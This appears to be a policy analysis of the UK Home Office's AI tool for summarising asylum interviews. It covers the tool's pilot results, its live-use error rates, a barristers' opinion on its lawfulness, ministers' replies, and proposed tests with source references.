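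"Sustained" most likely means that the reviewer let the decision stand, because the Home Office mentions reasons for not sustaining decisions, which would make little sense if it had only counted grants and refusals. The barristers have therefore probably misread the measure, but they are right that it reveals little, because the pass mark is unknown. In a normal year, about half of all decisions would pass if only QS1 and QS2 count as sustained, and 93% would if QS3 and QS4 count too. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a post in an immigration newsletter, explains that the Home Office considers decisions scored QS1 to QS4 "correct", although it returns those with QS3 or QS4 to the decision maker for correction. The post uses "sustained" for the results of appeals, a third meaning that does not fit an internal review.

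The pilot could have missed a large effect under any of these definitions. If reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and about half the decisions had passed, the pilot would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points. It would probably have missed a smaller difference.

A quality check can also come too late to help the applicant. ICIBI's earlier report, *An inspection of asylum casework August 2020 to May 2021*, records that staff often completed Calibre assessments after the decision had gone out.

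### From the pilot to full use

The Home Office evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it continuously in the early stages and evaluating it fully after deployment.

In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office had assessed the error rates of its asylum tools. The minister, Alex Norris, replied in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer of 20 April, with the pilot's figures and said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods. In a second answer, also titled *Asylum* (2026), Norris said that ACS was now operational and that its arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out". The Home Office therefore launched the tool before settling how to monitor it. Neither answer mentions adding source references.

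In October, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* presented the results of a six-month investigation based on ministers' answers and letters and on freedom of information requests. The group found that error rates were higher in samples from live use than in the pilot, and that Home Office experts had checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. It also claims that the summaries have no quality assurance, which is an overstatement because experts did check some, though very few.

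Illingworth reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or 22%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 28% if the sample was random. The Home Office has not published the marking form, so the criteria for failing a summary may differ from those the pilot's specialists used to remove one.

The two figures from live use are hard to reconcile. If 203 summaries were 0.3% of the total, ACS would have produced about 68,000 in little more than three months. That is more than the roughly 58,500 cases that Tuckett says were awaiting a first decision in October 2025. The figures may cover different periods, or staff may have generated several summaries for some cases.

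Despite this uncertainty, live use is riskier than the pilot. During the pilot, specialists stopped the faulty summaries they found from reaching decision makers. Now almost every summary, faulty or not, goes straight to the decision maker.

### The legal opinion

Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, commissioned the barristers' opinion. The barristers finished it in February 2026 and the group published it in March. It is advice for one side, based on public information, and a court might disagree with it. The group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* presents the opinion as opening the way to legal challenges, but the group's October summary of its investigation mentions no court case.

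The Open Rights Group opinion has three main criticisms of the tool's design and use:

- The summary has no references to the transcript, so decision makers cannot easily verify it.
- The Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool or show them the summary, so they cannot correct it.
- The barristers found no clear guidance or technical control to make decision makers read the whole transcript.

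They conclude that the Home Office risks breaching several duties:

- **Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights** requires a rigorous assessment of whether someone faces torture or inhuman treatment. Summaries that leave out or distort facts could undermine that assessment if other safeguards do not catch the problem.
- **The public-law duty of inquiry** requires the Home Office to measure the tool's errors, its effect on decisions and any bias, and to consider alternatives.
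- **The duty to consider relevant evidence** is at risk if the summary filters out an important answer. The decision may also rest on a mistake of fact.
- **Procedural fairness** entitles applicants to know that AI is involved and to receive the summary.
- **Data protection law** requires accurate personal data, notice of how an organisation uses it and a chance to correct it.
- **The public sector equality duty** requires the Home Office to consider how the tool affects different groups. The barristers could not confirm that it had, because its equality assessment was unpublished.

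The barristers accept that the arguments about missed evidence do not apply if decision makers use the summary as an aid and still properly consider all the source material. They doubt that this happens, because decision makers who read everything carefully would save little time. The pilot does not settle the question, since decision makers could have read the whole transcript quickly and still saved time.

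The arguments about fairness and data protection are stronger because they apply even if every decision maker reads every page. The Home Office could object that officials do not normally share their working notes, and that applicants can already obtain the transcript. However, an official who writes notes has read the interview, whereas the summary may be the first version of the interview that the decision maker sees. Sending the summary to the applicant would also cost very little.

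The barristers suggest instead a simpler tool that lists the paragraphs where each subject comes up. Such an index contains few statements that could be false, and it directs the decision maker back to the applicant's words. It could still miss a correction that the applicant words differently.

They also note that poor decisions cost money and cite a newspaper's figure of about £4,000 for each asylum appeal. Assuming a decision maker's time costs £25 an hour, the 23 minutes saved are worth just under £10. One extra appeal in about 420 cases would cancel that saving. The pilot was far too small to detect such a change.

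### The Home Office's answers

The Home Office's main reply to the opinion is that "AI will not decide asylum claims", as a spokesperson said, according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. This is accurate, because ACS gives no score and recommends no outcome, but a line such as "denies detention" in a summary can still influence the decision.

Ministers also point out that decision makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Norris told Parliament this, and said that quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted in support. The Home Office gave the same reason for not telling applicants about ACS, calling it an additional aid that does not replace the full transcript.

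In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to verify the tool's output against the original. Both accounts can be true, because a decision maker can read the whole transcript without checking each line of the summary against it, and may then write the decision with the summary open.

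A duty to read everything is also hard to keep under pressure. When Tuckett's office surveyed 252 decision makers in July 2025, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. The Home Office routinely checks the quality of only 2% of decisions.

The Home Office states that it completed impact assessments for both its asylum tools and that these show compliance with the equality duty. The assessments are unpublished, so nobody outside the Home Office can check whether they are thorough. The pilot could not rule out that summaries were worse for people of less common nationalities or for those who spoke through an interpreter.

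The June 2026 briefing adds that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the principles in the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for public bodies. Its explanation referred to the pilots, which took place before the Playbook appeared in February 2025. That is a fair point about the pilots but a weak one about the rollout, which came more than a year after the Playbook. Alsherif and Deen want the Home Office to suspend the tool, publish its assessments, allow an independent investigation and consult outside groups before any future use.

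No independent inspection has yet examined ACS in full use. Tuckett's team gathered its evidence before the rollout, and only six of the 252 decision makers it surveyed had used the tool. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's subjects, but will not confirm which it is considering. The inspector's office also referred to its earlier finding that one tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. That tool is a separate one the Home Office uses to search country policy, so the finding is not evidence about interview summaries. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

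### The explanation and tests this tool needs

On the published evidence, ACS is defensible as a guide for someone who also reads the transcript. The evidence does not support using it instead of the transcript, and the Home Office has not shown that nobody uses it that way.

Source references should come first. For the applicant who denied detention at question 15 and corrected this at question 90, the summary should read:

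"Said the authorities had never detained them (question 15). Later said the police kept them for two nights (question 90)."

Each number in the summary should link to the interview answer it refers to, shown with the questions around it. The summary should not describe the applicant as "inconsistent". A list of the answers that the summary does not cover should appear below it.

The Home Office could then test the tool on copies of closed interviews, with several summaries of each version.

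| Change to the transcript | What the summary should report | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | The denial and the correction | The tool overlooks the correction |
| Move the correction from question 90 to question 20 | The denial and the correction | If the tool reports the correction here but not at question 90, it neglects late answers |
| Remove the correction | Only the denial | The tool adds a detention that the applicant never described |
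| Change the first answer to "yes, for two nights", and make the later answer agree | Detention for two nights, with no denial | The tool falls back on a stock phrase |

These tests would show how the tool handles one kind of problem, but the Home Office also needs an error rate for ordinary cases. It should have an experienced caseworker and an immigration lawyer check a random sample of live summaries against the transcripts, and publish how they define an error. With 400 summaries and an error rate near 22%, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

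A seeded-error trial on closed cases could replace the interviews about over-reliance. In live cases, logging whether decision makers opened the transcript would identify cases where they certainly did not read it, although opening it would not prove that they had.

Finally, the Home Office should send the summary to the applicant before the decision. This would take time, and some applicants would need a translation. Officials might worry that applicants would use the chance to respond to improve their account, but the Home Office could limit responses to mistakes in the summary and ask for the relevant question number. For example, an applicant who reads "denies detention" would only have to point to question 90.
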